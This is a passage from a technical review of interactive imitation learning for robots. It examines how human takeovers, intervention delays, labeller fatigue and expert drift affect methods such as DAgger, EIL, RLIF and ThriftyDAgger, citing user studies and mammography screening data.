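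*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when real people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for 24 training runs in total. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function to rate every state and action. The robot's actions rated about the same just before a takeover as at other times, but the value of its state had usually levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. People were reacting more to a lack of progress than to any single bad action.

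Two studies of people supervising robots that explore an area suggest that many supervisors rely on visible signs of trouble to decide when to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for clear signs, such as the robot stopping, while an experienced participant stepped in because the robot's route was inefficient. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) watched for a robot that stopped, slowed down or went back over explored ground. In that study, a learned rule for alerting the person reduced workload and improved performance. Without such alerts, the first label of an intervention often comes after the robot has been stuck for some time, so the action that got it stuck has no label.

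### Treating silence as approval

Spencer and colleagues' own method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also uses the time when the person does nothing. The learner gives each action in each state a score and takes the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores to satisfy three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

- In steps well before a takeover, and in runs without one, the learner's action must score at most B, since the person let it pass.
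- In the last steps before a takeover, the learner's action must score above B.
- During a takeover, the person's action must score lower than every other action in that state.

The loss is the total amount by which the scores violate these conditions. It again covers the states the learner visits, so DAgger's no-regret argument carries over. But Spencer and colleagues take the approvals as given, assuming that the person takes over as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region. If the person doesn't, the learner can have low regret and still have a bad policy.

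In a test on a real one-tenth-scale car, the policy had to learn a sharp right turn from a human supervisor. It stopped colliding after 311 steps of human control with EIL and 223 with HG-DAgger, while cloning still failed after 1,680. However, HG-DAgger's final policy weaved because it had learned mainly from abrupt recoveries. Its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human's, while EIL's was about a fifth jerkier than the human's. In this test, the approvals made the driving smoother but did not reduce the amount of human control needed.

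The supervisor had trained to intervene very consistently. In a simulated racing game, a neural network decided when to intervene, and it rated similar states very differently. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first, then stopped improving.

Inattention makes a person's silence a much less reliable sign that the arm is moving well, but it affects the reliability of takeovers far less. Suppose 10% of the arm's short stretches of movement are bad, and an attentive person takes over in 95% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. A stretch without a takeover then has a 0.6% chance of being bad. If the person looks away half the time, that chance rises to 5.6%. The share of takeovers that mark a bad stretch stays at 68%, because inattention halves takeovers in good and bad stretches alike. Attention tends to fade during a long session, so silence deserves less weight later in the session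 than early on.

Engineers can use data to estimate when people will intervene, instead of assuming a rule. *MILE* (2025) does this with a model of when and how a person takes over. In a study with a real robot, users intervened about 30–40% of the time, and the model predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network classifier did.

### What a two-second delay does

Suppose the arm starts to push the mug towards the edge of the table at step 40. The person notices late and takes over at step 60, two seconds afterwards. The 20 steps from 40 to 59 were all bad. EIL marks a fixed number of steps before the takeover as bad and everything earlier as acceptable:

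| Steps marked as bad | Bad steps accepted by mistake | Good steps marked as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Last 5 (55–59) | 15 | 0 |
| Last 15 (45–59) | 5 | 0 |
| Last 30 (30–59) | 0 | 10 |

Spencer and colleagues used a window of 15 steps for their car because its controller planned 15 steps ahead. In this example, that window labels steps 40 to 44 as good, although the push had begun by then and a small correction would have been enough. Training then encourages the learner to repeat the start of the mistake. A fixed window can't fit every run when the person's delay varies. A window of 20 steps would be exactly right here, but if the same person reacts within half a second on the next run, it would label 15 good steps as bad.

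*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tested this with human experts in a driving simulator. The researchers asked the experts to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved, but some experts also intervened late because they didn't react in time, and others because they waited to see whether the car would recover. On a four-lane motorway, a policy trained with EIL crashed or left the road in every test run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger, even though the researchers counted only states more than 30 steps before a takeover as approved. On a roundabout and at a junction, EIL failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger, so a lack of intervention can still be useful feedback when experts intervene late.

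Late interventions also harm HG-DAgger, which does not learn from the periods when the expert doesn't intervene. They show the learner how to recover from a serious error but not how to avoid it. On a simulated humanoid with a trained policy as the expert, HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 when interventions were prompt, 3,714 when they were moderately late and 3,343 when they were very late, with the same amount of data each time.

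In the paper's remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the person rates each takeover on a scale from 1, when the robot had made only a minor mistake, to 4, when the person could no longer prevent a crash. The software then learns a cost for each action by comparing the total costs of whole stretches of driving, so nobody has to say which step was at fault. If even a tolerant person took over during one stretch and a strict person let another pass, the first must have had the higher total. On the motorway, LfDI's policy failed in 34% of runs. It failed in 58% when the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with the tolerance they had asked the experts to show. People's own estimates of how late they took over were therefore useful, though the researchers had to collect more than 2,200 interventions for this task.

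### The takeover as a penalty

All these methods copy the person's corrections to some extent. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has judged the situation correctly, but the car shouldn't learn to brake hard at the last moment.

RLIF gives the learner a reward of −1 for the action just before a takeover and 0 for every other action. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to avoid takeovers. The person's corrections enter the data as examples of what can happen, and the learner can do something better.

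The method needs the timing of takeovers to carry information. Luo and colleagues imagine a person with two policies. The person acts according to π_exp, which may be clumsy, but judges the robot by a reference policy π_ref, which may be much better. If the robot's action is worse than the preferred one by more than δ, measured by the total cost that follows, the person intervenes with probability β. Otherwise they intervene with probability 1 − β. β must exceed one half. In the notation used here, with T in place of the paper's discounted horizon, the learned policy π satisfies

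J(π) ≤ min{J(π_ref), J(π_exp)} + Tδε

where ε is the rate at which π disagrees with π_exp or with π_ref, whichever is larger. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only J(π_exp) in place of the minimum. Suppose the person's own driving would cost 20 per attempt, their judgement matches a policy that costs 5, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. RLIF's bound is 5 + 10 = 15, which is better than the person, while DAgger's is 30.

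Luo and colleagues conclude from their bounds that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the bounds are only upper limits, and ε may differ between them. If π_exp and π_ref often disagree, no policy can match both, so ε can't be small. The proof also assumes that the person's own actions would not trigger a takeover, which limits how clumsy the person can be.

Computed experts of different quality supervised three simulated robots. The table shows success rates in percent for the hand. For the other two robots, it shows scores on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

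| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turning a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Hand turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With a weak expert, RLIF did far better than HG-DAgger on all three tasks, but it lost most of this advantage on the hand and the walker when takeovers were random. The main walker results used an unusual expert, which walked at a level of 20 but intervened according to the judgement of a policy at 110. RLIF tolerates poor control much better than poor judgement about when to intervene. Its score on the walker fell from 103 to 67 when the judging policy was at 60, and to 34 when it was at 10.

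A human operator also trained a real robot arm with RLIF. In about 20 minutes, the arm learned to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds. These tests show that the timing of one operator's interventions was informative enough to train the arm on these tasks, but they don't show that people intervene as the theorem's model assumes.

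The eight participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study responded to stalled progress instead of the latest action. RLIF may still work with such people, because reinforcement learning can assign part of the penalty for an intervention to earlier actions. But simulations that use the wrong model of when people intervene may favour the wrong algorithm. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six algorithms by their results with real users and with simulated ones. The two rankings matched exactly when the simulated users intervened because of stalled progress, and less closely when they judged single actions. This evidence is limited because the study compared only six algorithms and the researchers had tuned the progress model on human data.

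Even when a person always intervenes on time, the interventions may leave the goal unclear. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a supervisor who stops a spacecraft when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the stops by never landing. Its reward does not favor policies that finish the task over others that also cause no takeovers. Their method, RIFT, adds a penalty for departing from the policy the learner started with, so the learner keeps what it already knew about landing. This works only if the starting policy contains useful information about the task.

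### Interventions in current robot training

Large systems still rely on the assumption that human corrections are good. After initial training, engineers often use interventions to improve vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *π∗0.6* (2025) marks every human correction as a good action, which its developers call reasonable if experts always correct well.

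Evidence from real operators contradicts that condition. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, people's corrections were rated lower than their own demonstrations under the reference policy. The final learned policies also tended to choose different, higher-rated actions in the same states. Some differences were strategic, such as whether to grasp an object from the left or the right. A person who sees only the robot's current movement may push it towards a plan it was not following.

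*ROVE* (2026) explains why human control is especially poor at the start of a takeover. Its operators controlled a humanoid robot through motion capture of their own bodies. They first had to match the robot's awkward pose, and even skilled operators hesitated or pulled a hand back before making progress. HG-DAgger trained its policy to imitate all of these movements. On two tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, that policy hesitated too, and it succeeded less often than the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

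ROVE separates the operator's adjustment from the recovery that follows and learns to favour actions that lead to good outcomes. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. When the penalty for needing help came at the start of the takeover instead of after the adjustment, whiteboard success was 50% (10 of 20 trials) instead of 65% (13 of 20), with other settings equal. With so few trials, the effect of the penalty's placement remains uncertain.

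Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, tracked how poor interventions affected learning over time in eight tasks on two real robot arms. HG-DAgger did well in the first ten minutes. On the hardest task, hanging a decorative knot on a small hook, its success rate later dropped to 40% as poor interventions accumulated. The researchers' method, SiLRI, reached a stable 100% after an hour. It imitates people closely in states where their actions agree, and in states where their actions vary it relies more on a reward for finishing the task. This handles inconsistency, but SiLRI will also closely imitate a mistake that a person makes every time.

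In another test, one skilled and one unskilled operator trained a robot to push a T-shaped block. After an hour, HG-DAgger's average success was 63%, with a lower confidence limit of 40%, while SiLRI stayed at about 74%. Two operators are too few to show how much people differ in general. Zhao and colleagues also gave operators written rules for when to intervene, because correcting every small error made the policies dependent on help.

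Recent systems treat the steps before a takeover differently. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses a fixed number of them as evidence of the failing behaviour, as EIL did. *HELP* (2026) argues for cutting recorded runs into segments, because copying whole runs teaches avoidable failures and discarding them loses the recoveries. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) credits the run's success or failure only to the steps after the person hands control back. Otherwise a success would reward the mistakes that led to the takeover, and a failure would count against the person's correction. For the arm that began to push the mug at step 40, this rule avoids treating any of the bad steps as good, however late the person took over, but it also leaves out the 40 good steps before them.

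## Fatigue and missing answers

Labelling a robot's states and supervising it are both tiring, and a tired person may make more mistakes or stop answering. NAILGUN's guarantee allows the error rate to rise during training, as long as it stays below a ceiling. But the learner's own questions may cause that rise, and none of the guarantees so far account for this.

### An expert who tires with every label

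Suppose the arm has two possible actions in each state, and the person's error rate on the k-th label of a session is

η_k = 0.05 + 0.001k

The numbers are invented. At five seconds per label, the error rate rises from 5% to 25% in about 17 minutes and reaches 50%, the level of a coin toss, after 450 labels, or about 38 minutes. That increase per label suits labels that a person considers one at a time, but it is too steep for the kart driver, who gave five labels a second just by steering and would have reached 50% after 90 seconds.

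The number of labels needed to find the right action grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so the value of one label is proportional to (1 − 2η)². This factor falls from 0.81 at the start to 0.25 at k = 200 and zero at k = 450, after which the labels are wrong more often than right.

| Labels given | Error rate | Value of the next label | Wrong choice, equal weights | Wrong choice, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
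| 100 | 15% | 0.49 | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 25% | 0.25 | 9% | 8% |
| 300 | 35% | 0.09 | 7% | 5% |
| 450 | 50% | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 600 | 65% | misleading | 26% | 5% |

The last two columns give upper limits on the chance that the learner picks the wrong action in a state. These limits apply when the expert's mistakes are independent and the learner asks about each of 20 states equally often, in random order. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent votes, gives a limit of exp(−V/2). For a majority vote, V is the number of labels per state times the square of their average margin. If the learner weights each label by its margin instead, V is the sum of the squared margins.

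With equal weights, the limit is lowest after 300 labels. The next 150 labels are still right more often than wrong, but they make the vote less reliable because they count as much as the more accurate early ones.

When the expert tires with each answer, an unnecessary question makes every later answer in the session worse, whereas with a fixed error rate it only takes up time. If the learner requests 200 useful labels at the start, their total value is about 101. If 100 unnecessary questions come first, the total value of the same 200 labels is only about 53. DAgger produces many unnecessary questions. Querying only when the learner is uncertain avoids them, but it tends to leave the hard questions for late in training, when the expert may be most tired.

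### Policy regret

Static regret compares the learner with a fixed alternative on the labels the person actually gave. It does not account for the different labels the person would have given if the learner had asked fewer questions.

Suppose the engineers choose before each session whether it will be long or short. The loss is 0 if the session produces as many useful labels as possible and 1 if it produces none. A long session leaves the person tired for the next one, while a short one lets them recover.

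| State of the person | Loss of a long session | Loss of a short session |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Tired | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Over 50 sessions, always choosing the long one gives a total loss of 0.2 + 49 × 0.6 = 29.6. Static regret compares this with giving short sessions to the same tired person, which would total 34.6, so the regret is zero. But a person given only short sessions would never have been tired, and the total would have been 15. Always choosing short sessions nevertheless has a static regret of 5, because on any single day a long session with a rested person has a lower loss. An algorithm with low static regret therefore learns to choose the long sessions that tire the expert.

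Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. Let x_i be the choice in round i, and let the loss f_i depend on all the choices so far. The two measures are

static regret = Σ f_i(x_1, …, x_i) − min_y Σ f_i(x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y)

policy regret = Σ f_i(x_1, …, x_i) − min_y Σ f_i(y, …, y)

Policy regret compares the learner's losses with those it would have had if it had made the same choice y from the beginning. In the example, it is 14.6 for long sessions and zero for short ones. Policy regret and static regret are the same if earlier choices don't affect later losses. If they do, static regret has no natural interpretation, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018).

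No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every possible expert. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first choice. The human equivalent would be someone so annoyed by a long first session that they press buttons at random from then on. A learner that starts with a long session loses in every later round, whatever it does. Starting with a short session doesn't help in general, since another expert might react the opposite way.

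A guarantee on policy regret is possible if the person's answers depend only on the current session and the previous m sessions. The learner keeps the same choice for a block of sessions, averages their losses and passes the average to an ordinary learning algorithm. After the first m sessions of a block, the person is reacting only to the current choice, so the average is close to the loss the learner would have had if it had always made that choice. With a fixed number of options, policy regret over N sessions then grows with N^(2/3), so the average per session approaches zero.

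However, with two options and m = 1, the explicit bound guarantees an average policy regret of at most 0.1 only after about 78,000 sessions. Engineers would do better to make each round a full day, because if the person recovers overnight, m is zero and low static regret is enough.

They also need a loss that depends only on recent sessions. The learner keeps training on old labels, so the arm's performance depends on every session since the start, even if the person sleeps well. The error rate of the day's labels on states with known answers is a more suitable loss.

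### How much people's answers change over time

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the students.

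Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But even a random sequence with the dataset's final mix of labels (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral) has runs averaging 1.6 labels. A careful student who began to call doubtful tweets neutral would also have produced longer runs.

The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of that change came before their agreement fell. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time they labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches, which took longer, coincided with deadlines and exam preparation. Tiredness, low motivation and diverging standards could each explain the decline, and agreement is only an indirect measure of accuracy.

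Larger datasets show much less decline. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed nine million annotations made by paid online workers over three to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers. The workers also became faster. A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their final accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. But these workers could stop whenever they liked, and averages over months can hide a decline within each day.

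Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined changes in accuracy within single sessions, using data from 2,571 people who had each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories. Only 18 people lost more accuracy between the first and second hundred labels than the person in the invented example, who would lose 10 percentage points. Half of those 18 had failed the built-in attention checks. Accuracy also didn't change at a steady rate. One person was nearly perfect for 120 pictures and then got sharply worse, while another had a bad stretch of about 20 pictures and recovered.

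The strongest evidence from experts comes from breast cancer screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who read the mammograms of over a million women in England. The specialists detected cancer at the same rate throughout 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they sent for further tests fell from 4.66% at the first case to 3.24% at the 200th, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

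Test conditions can give the opposite result from real work. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. In the English screening programme, that share rose from 95.3% to 96.5% over a long session. Missing a cancer in the programme had real consequences, and the specialists chose their own pace and breaks.

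People who label recorded states can usually pause at will, but someone supervising a moving robot can't, so radar monitoring may be a closer comparison. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review a study from the Second World War in which operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after 45. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Most of these people did not show a steady rise in errors, so for robot teaching I would treat one as a risk to test for.

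### Fatigue, boredom, practice and changed standards

Engineers need to know why labels change, because rest won't correct a changed standard and may be unnecessary for someone who is only bored. The type of error helps to tell these causes apart. Suppose a person watches clips of the arm and flags bad movements. At first they flag 95% of the bad clips and 10% of the good ones. An hour later they flag 85% and 3%. They miss more, but they also raise fewer false alarms. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart as

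d′ = z(share of bad clips flagged) − z(share of good clips flagged)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Here d′ is 2.9 both times, so the person has become more reluctant to flag but no worse at telling good from bad. If they had flagged 85% of the bad clips and 18% of the good ones, d′ would have dropped to about 2.0, which would suggest fatigue or boredom. The mammography specialists showed the first pattern, a shift in their threshold.

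| Cause | What it does to the labels | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Lower d′, which rest restores | Give breaks at random times |
| Boredom | Lower d′, which a change of task restores | Compare a rest with an equally demanding new task |
| Practice | Faster or better labels, still present the next day | Compare the first labels of each session |
| Changed standard | One type of error rises while the other falls | Include known good and known bad clips |
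| Harder states | More errors by everyone on the same states | Give different people different orders |

The English data came from a trial that could rule out the last of these causes. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and in half of the trial the second specialist read the cases in reverse order. According to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the aim was to prevent both specialists from reaching the same cases when they were least alert. The design also separates the effect of a case's position from the effect of the case itself. Both specialists sent fewer women for tests as their own session went on, so the mix of cases did not cause the decline.

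A break can reset an expert's standard as well as relieve fatigue, so recovery afterwards is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) found that seven readers at one centre sent more women for tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

In interactive imitation, labels can also get worse because the learner's questions get harder. Engineers can tell this apart from fatigue by saving some states from the first round and mixing them into later sessions for the expert to relabel.

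### Answers missing for a reason

A tired person may also skip questions, and how much this matters depends on which ones they skip. Suppose a round contains 900 easy states and 100 hard ones, and the learner is wrong in 1% of the easy states and 40% of the hard ones. Its true rate of disagreement is 4.9%. If the person skips a tenth of the questions at random, about 900 answers remain, and the estimate is still 4.9% on average because random skipping doesn't change the expected mix of easy and hard states.

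Now suppose the person answers every easy question but only ten of the hard ones. The engineers receive 910 answers, slightly more than before, but the estimated disagreement is 1.4%. With u = 2 and T = 100, they would calculate a bound of 2.9 on the extra cost, when the correct bound is 9.8. Training also gives little weight to the hard states, since they make up only about 1% of the data.

If the software records which states it showed, the engineers can estimate how likely the person was to answer in each kind of state and divide each answer's weight by that probability. Each hard answer then counts ten times, which brings the estimate back to 4.9% on average. But the estimate for hard states now depends on only ten answers, so a single different answer would change the total by one percentage point. The correction also fails if the person answers no hard questions, or skips those they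 find confusing for reasons the recorded state doesn't show. Intermittent quantile tracking, covered in the next section, handles occasional answers when the learner estimates its own uncertainty.

Stopping early creates a less obvious gap. If the person labels attempts in the order the arm made them and stops after an hour, the missing labels all come from the latest attempts. If the policy changed during the session, the unlabeled states are those the newest policy reached, which the engineers know least about. Shuffling the order spreads the missing labels randomly across the session. Engineers could shuffle short clips rather than single frames, which would hide how the arm was moving.

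People can postpone hard questions as well as skip them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked for this because radiologists sometimes leave difficult cases until later, which would make their results look worse at the end of a session even if they were fully alert.

Sometimes people stop answering altogether. In an experiment with 1,134 online workers, Hata and colleagues varied how accurate workers had to be for their work to be accepted. Workers didn't adjust their effort to the threshold. Those above it carried on as usual, while those below it tended to leave. These departures raise the average quality of the labels, but they can also hide fatigue. If everyone who tires quits, the accuracy of those who remain looks constant. Engineers should therefore compare each person's late labels with their early ones, and record when and why people stop.

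### Fewer questions and fewer switches

If the supervisor gives ThriftyDAgger a budget of 1%, it sets its thresholds for unfamiliarity and risk at the values that only 1% of the robot's past states exceed. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could change over time and be lower at night, for example, when fewer operators are available. Engineers could also lower it during a session.

In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots that had to place a ring over a peg. Each person used all four methods in a random order, for 350 time steps each. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots. With the other three methods, they played a card-matching memory game between requests for help.

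| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Seconds in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game | 533 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 |

The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best methods, and people found 58% more pairs. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it hard to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger kept interrupting their game, often with requests about very similar states.

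Each method ran for only 10 to 13 minutes, and the researchers did not measure whether people's corrections got worse. The study therefore shows a lower workload, but not whether that would prevent fatigue over several hours.

In another of their experiments, a human trained a single simulated robot on the same task. ThriftyDAgger handed control to the human 84 times and LazyDAgger 82 times, but ThriftyDAgger's interventions were much longer, requiring about 4,150 human actions compared with 1,000. ThriftyDAgger's policy was better, with 73 successes in 100 trials compared with 48. The two methods are about equally tiring if fatigue comes from switching, but ThriftyDAgger is far more tiring during training if each action adds to fatigue, as in the invented example.

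### Breaks, check items and weights

In the invented example, breaks make the labels much more valuable. If a rest returns the error rate to 5%, two sessions of 200 labels have a total value of about 201, compared with 121 for 400 labels in a row, even with the best weights.

Evidence from real work is less favourable to breaks. After a break of at least 20 minutes, the mammography specialists went back to sending more women for unnecessary tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the experts choose. They also describe a study in which airport baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could choose to take a break detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. However, Hata and colleagues cite evidence that people misjudge how much rest they need and return to work before they have recovered.

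Check items, which are states with known answers, can show whether a particular person needs a break. If the engineers mix 20 of them into a session and suggest a rest after four mistakes on them, a person with a 5% error rate would reach four mistakes 1.6% of the time, and a person with a 25% error rate would do so 77% of the time. The 20 extra labels also add two percentage points to the error rate in the example. People may remember items, so the set should be large enough to vary them.

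Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend repeating a small fixed set of items at the start of each batch, and raising an alert when runs of identical labels average more than 1.8 labels. The alert won't transfer directly to robots. A gripper moving towards a mug may need the same action for 30 steps, so long runs are normal. Engineers would have to compare an expert's runs with those the same person produces in the same states when rested.

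Engineers who know how the error rate rises can also give later labels less weight. In the table at the start, this lowers the limit on wrong choices after 450 labels from 10% to 5%. But if the person's error rate stayed at 5%, the same weights would waste a quarter of the labels' total value. Since most people in the large datasets hardly got worse, the weights should come from each person's own check items rather than a general fatigue curve. Lower weights for late labels also reduce the influence of the newest policy's states, unless the engineers have shuffled the order of the states.

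### Choosing who answers, and when

If several people are available, the software can pass questions to whoever is least tired. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested this with simulated annotators whose mood and fatigue varied over the day. A recommender system ranked them by past accuracy, mood and fatigue. This ranking reduced labelling errors compared with ignoring mood and fatigue, whether fatigue lowered performance by 2% or 4%, although the trained models improved less. The simulation supplied each annotator's mood and fatigue, which a real team would have to measure.

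With only one person, the software can still choose which questions to ask them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that either classify an image themselves or pass it to a human. Its method, FALCON, includes the number of images the human has already handled in the state. The simulated human improves briefly while warming up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses who handles each image, within limits on the human's share of the work. Because it plans over the whole session, it can keep the person fresh for later images, an effect that static regret ignores.

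Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over different divisions of work between human and machine. When simulated experts tired rapidly, in a pattern FALCON had not specifically trained on, it scored 71.7 and the best rival scored 67.5. FALCON still led by 79.7 to 77.3 when the experts hardly tired, so part of its advantage must come from something other than how it handles fatigue. The simulation assumes that every image is equally tiring and that experts don't recover during a session.

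Mou and colleagues' system learns patterns from an expert's past sessions instead of assuming a fixed curve, and it also receives feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were correct. They tested it on three of the 18 people whose accuracy had dropped, chosen because their changes followed a clear pattern. When they replayed these people's real answers, the system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations of the same people, removing the feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the time in the session already predicted most of the change. Feedback helped more when the simulated expert had an unexpected lapse.

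The system gets feedback only when it queries the person, so if it stops querying someone who is tired, it cannot detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending the person an occasional case to check. For the arm, engineers could use one of the saved check states, since they already know the right answer and a mistake would not enter the training data.

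## Experts whose skill or preferences change

Rest usually restores a tired person's accuracy, but other changes last. Over months of teaching, a person may get better with the controller, decide they want something different, or apply a standard more loosely. Drift is any such change in the policy or preferences behind an expert's labels. DAgger's guarantee does not cover drift, and *ACORN* (2025), a paper on robotic manipulation, notes that most studies of interactive imitation learning still assume a stationary expert.

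### Which expert to match

An operator who is new to the controller pushes the stick too far and stops late, but after a few weeks places the gripper well. The early labels were failed attempts at what the operator can do now, so the learner should match the operator's final behavior.

A skilled person who has taught the arm to lift mugs by the rim may come to prefer the handle. Both sets of labels were correct when the person gave them. The learner should match the expert's current preference, which may change again.

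Suppose a person's job is to reject weak grasps. In the first week they reject every grasp that lets the mug wobble, but by the tenth week they accept some wobbling without having decided to relax the standard. The latest labels are then the worst guide, and the learner should instead match the person's earlier judgments, which followed a standard they had thought about.

In each case the late labels differ from the early ones, and the labels alone may not show why. Favouring recent labels helps with the new operator and the change of mind, but makes the drifting standard worse. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one or neither, and conclude that it depends on why the preference changed.

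*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies demonstrations that come from one expert in training and another in testing. Its guarantee depends on how closely a single policy can agree with both experts. If one expert grasps a mug by the rim and the other by the handle, no policy can do both at once, so engineers have to choose which expert to match.

### How old labels slow the learner down

Suppose a person teaches a robot arm where to put a mug on a shelf, labeling positions from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. They want the mug at 0 for 50 rounds and at 1 for the next 50. DAgger refits to all the labels, and with a squared loss the best fit to conflicting labels for the same state is their average. After 100 rounds the arm puts the mug at 0.5, where the person never wanted it.

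After k rounds at the new target, the error is 50/(50 + k), so the arm needs 450 rounds to come within 0.1. If the choice is between two separate actions, such as rim and handle, the learner keeps the old one until the new labels outnumber the old. In both cases, recovery takes longer when the change comes later.

A learner that uses only the last 10 rounds recovers completely 10 rounds after the expert changes, but its average is noisier. If each round's label has a random error of 0.3, averaging 100 rounds reduces the error to 0.03, while averaging 10 reduces it only to 0.09. Other weightings fall in between, such as multiplying the weight of old labels by 0.9 after every round or letting the weights grow with the round number. *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) gives round n a weight of n^p to learn faster from an expert who never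 changes, but this also moves the average towards recent labels.

| Weighting | Position after 100 rounds | Rounds needed to come within 0.1 of the new target | Random error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds equal | 0.50 | 450 | 0.03 |
| Weight n² for round n | 0.87 | 59 | 0.04 |
| Factor of 0.9 per round | 0.99 | 22 | 0.07 |
| Last 10 rounds only | 1.00 | 9 | 0.09 |

The n² weights do well here because the change comes early. If the change came after 500 rounds, the learner would need about 580 more rounds to get within 0.1, but the last two rows would stay the same.

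If the target moves steadily by v per round, a window of w rounds trails it by v(w − 1)/2. A longer window increases this lag but reduces noise. With a random error of σ per round, the best length is roughly the cube root of 2σ²/v². For σ = 0.3, that is 12 or 13 rounds if the target moves by 0.01 per round, and 57 if it moves by 0.001. Engineers seldom know v in advance, so they have to estimate it from repeated questions.

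Windows and discounts also remove labels that are still correct. Suppose the arm tipped a mug only once, in round 3, and the person showed how to catch it. That demonstration is still useful after the person switches from gripping the rim to gripping the handle, but a ten-round window deletes it. DAgger keeps all its data so that the policy learns what to do in rare states. When a change affects only some states, asking the person to relabel those states preserves more useful data than dropping whole rounds.

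### An expert who settles down

Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, analyse an expert whose policy changes during training but approaches a final one. The loss is the squared distance between the learner's action and the label. Let d_i be the average distance between the labels from round i and those the final expert would give in the same states. Let A be the largest possible distance between two actions. They prove that

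regret against the final expert ≤ ordinary regret + 4A Σ d_i

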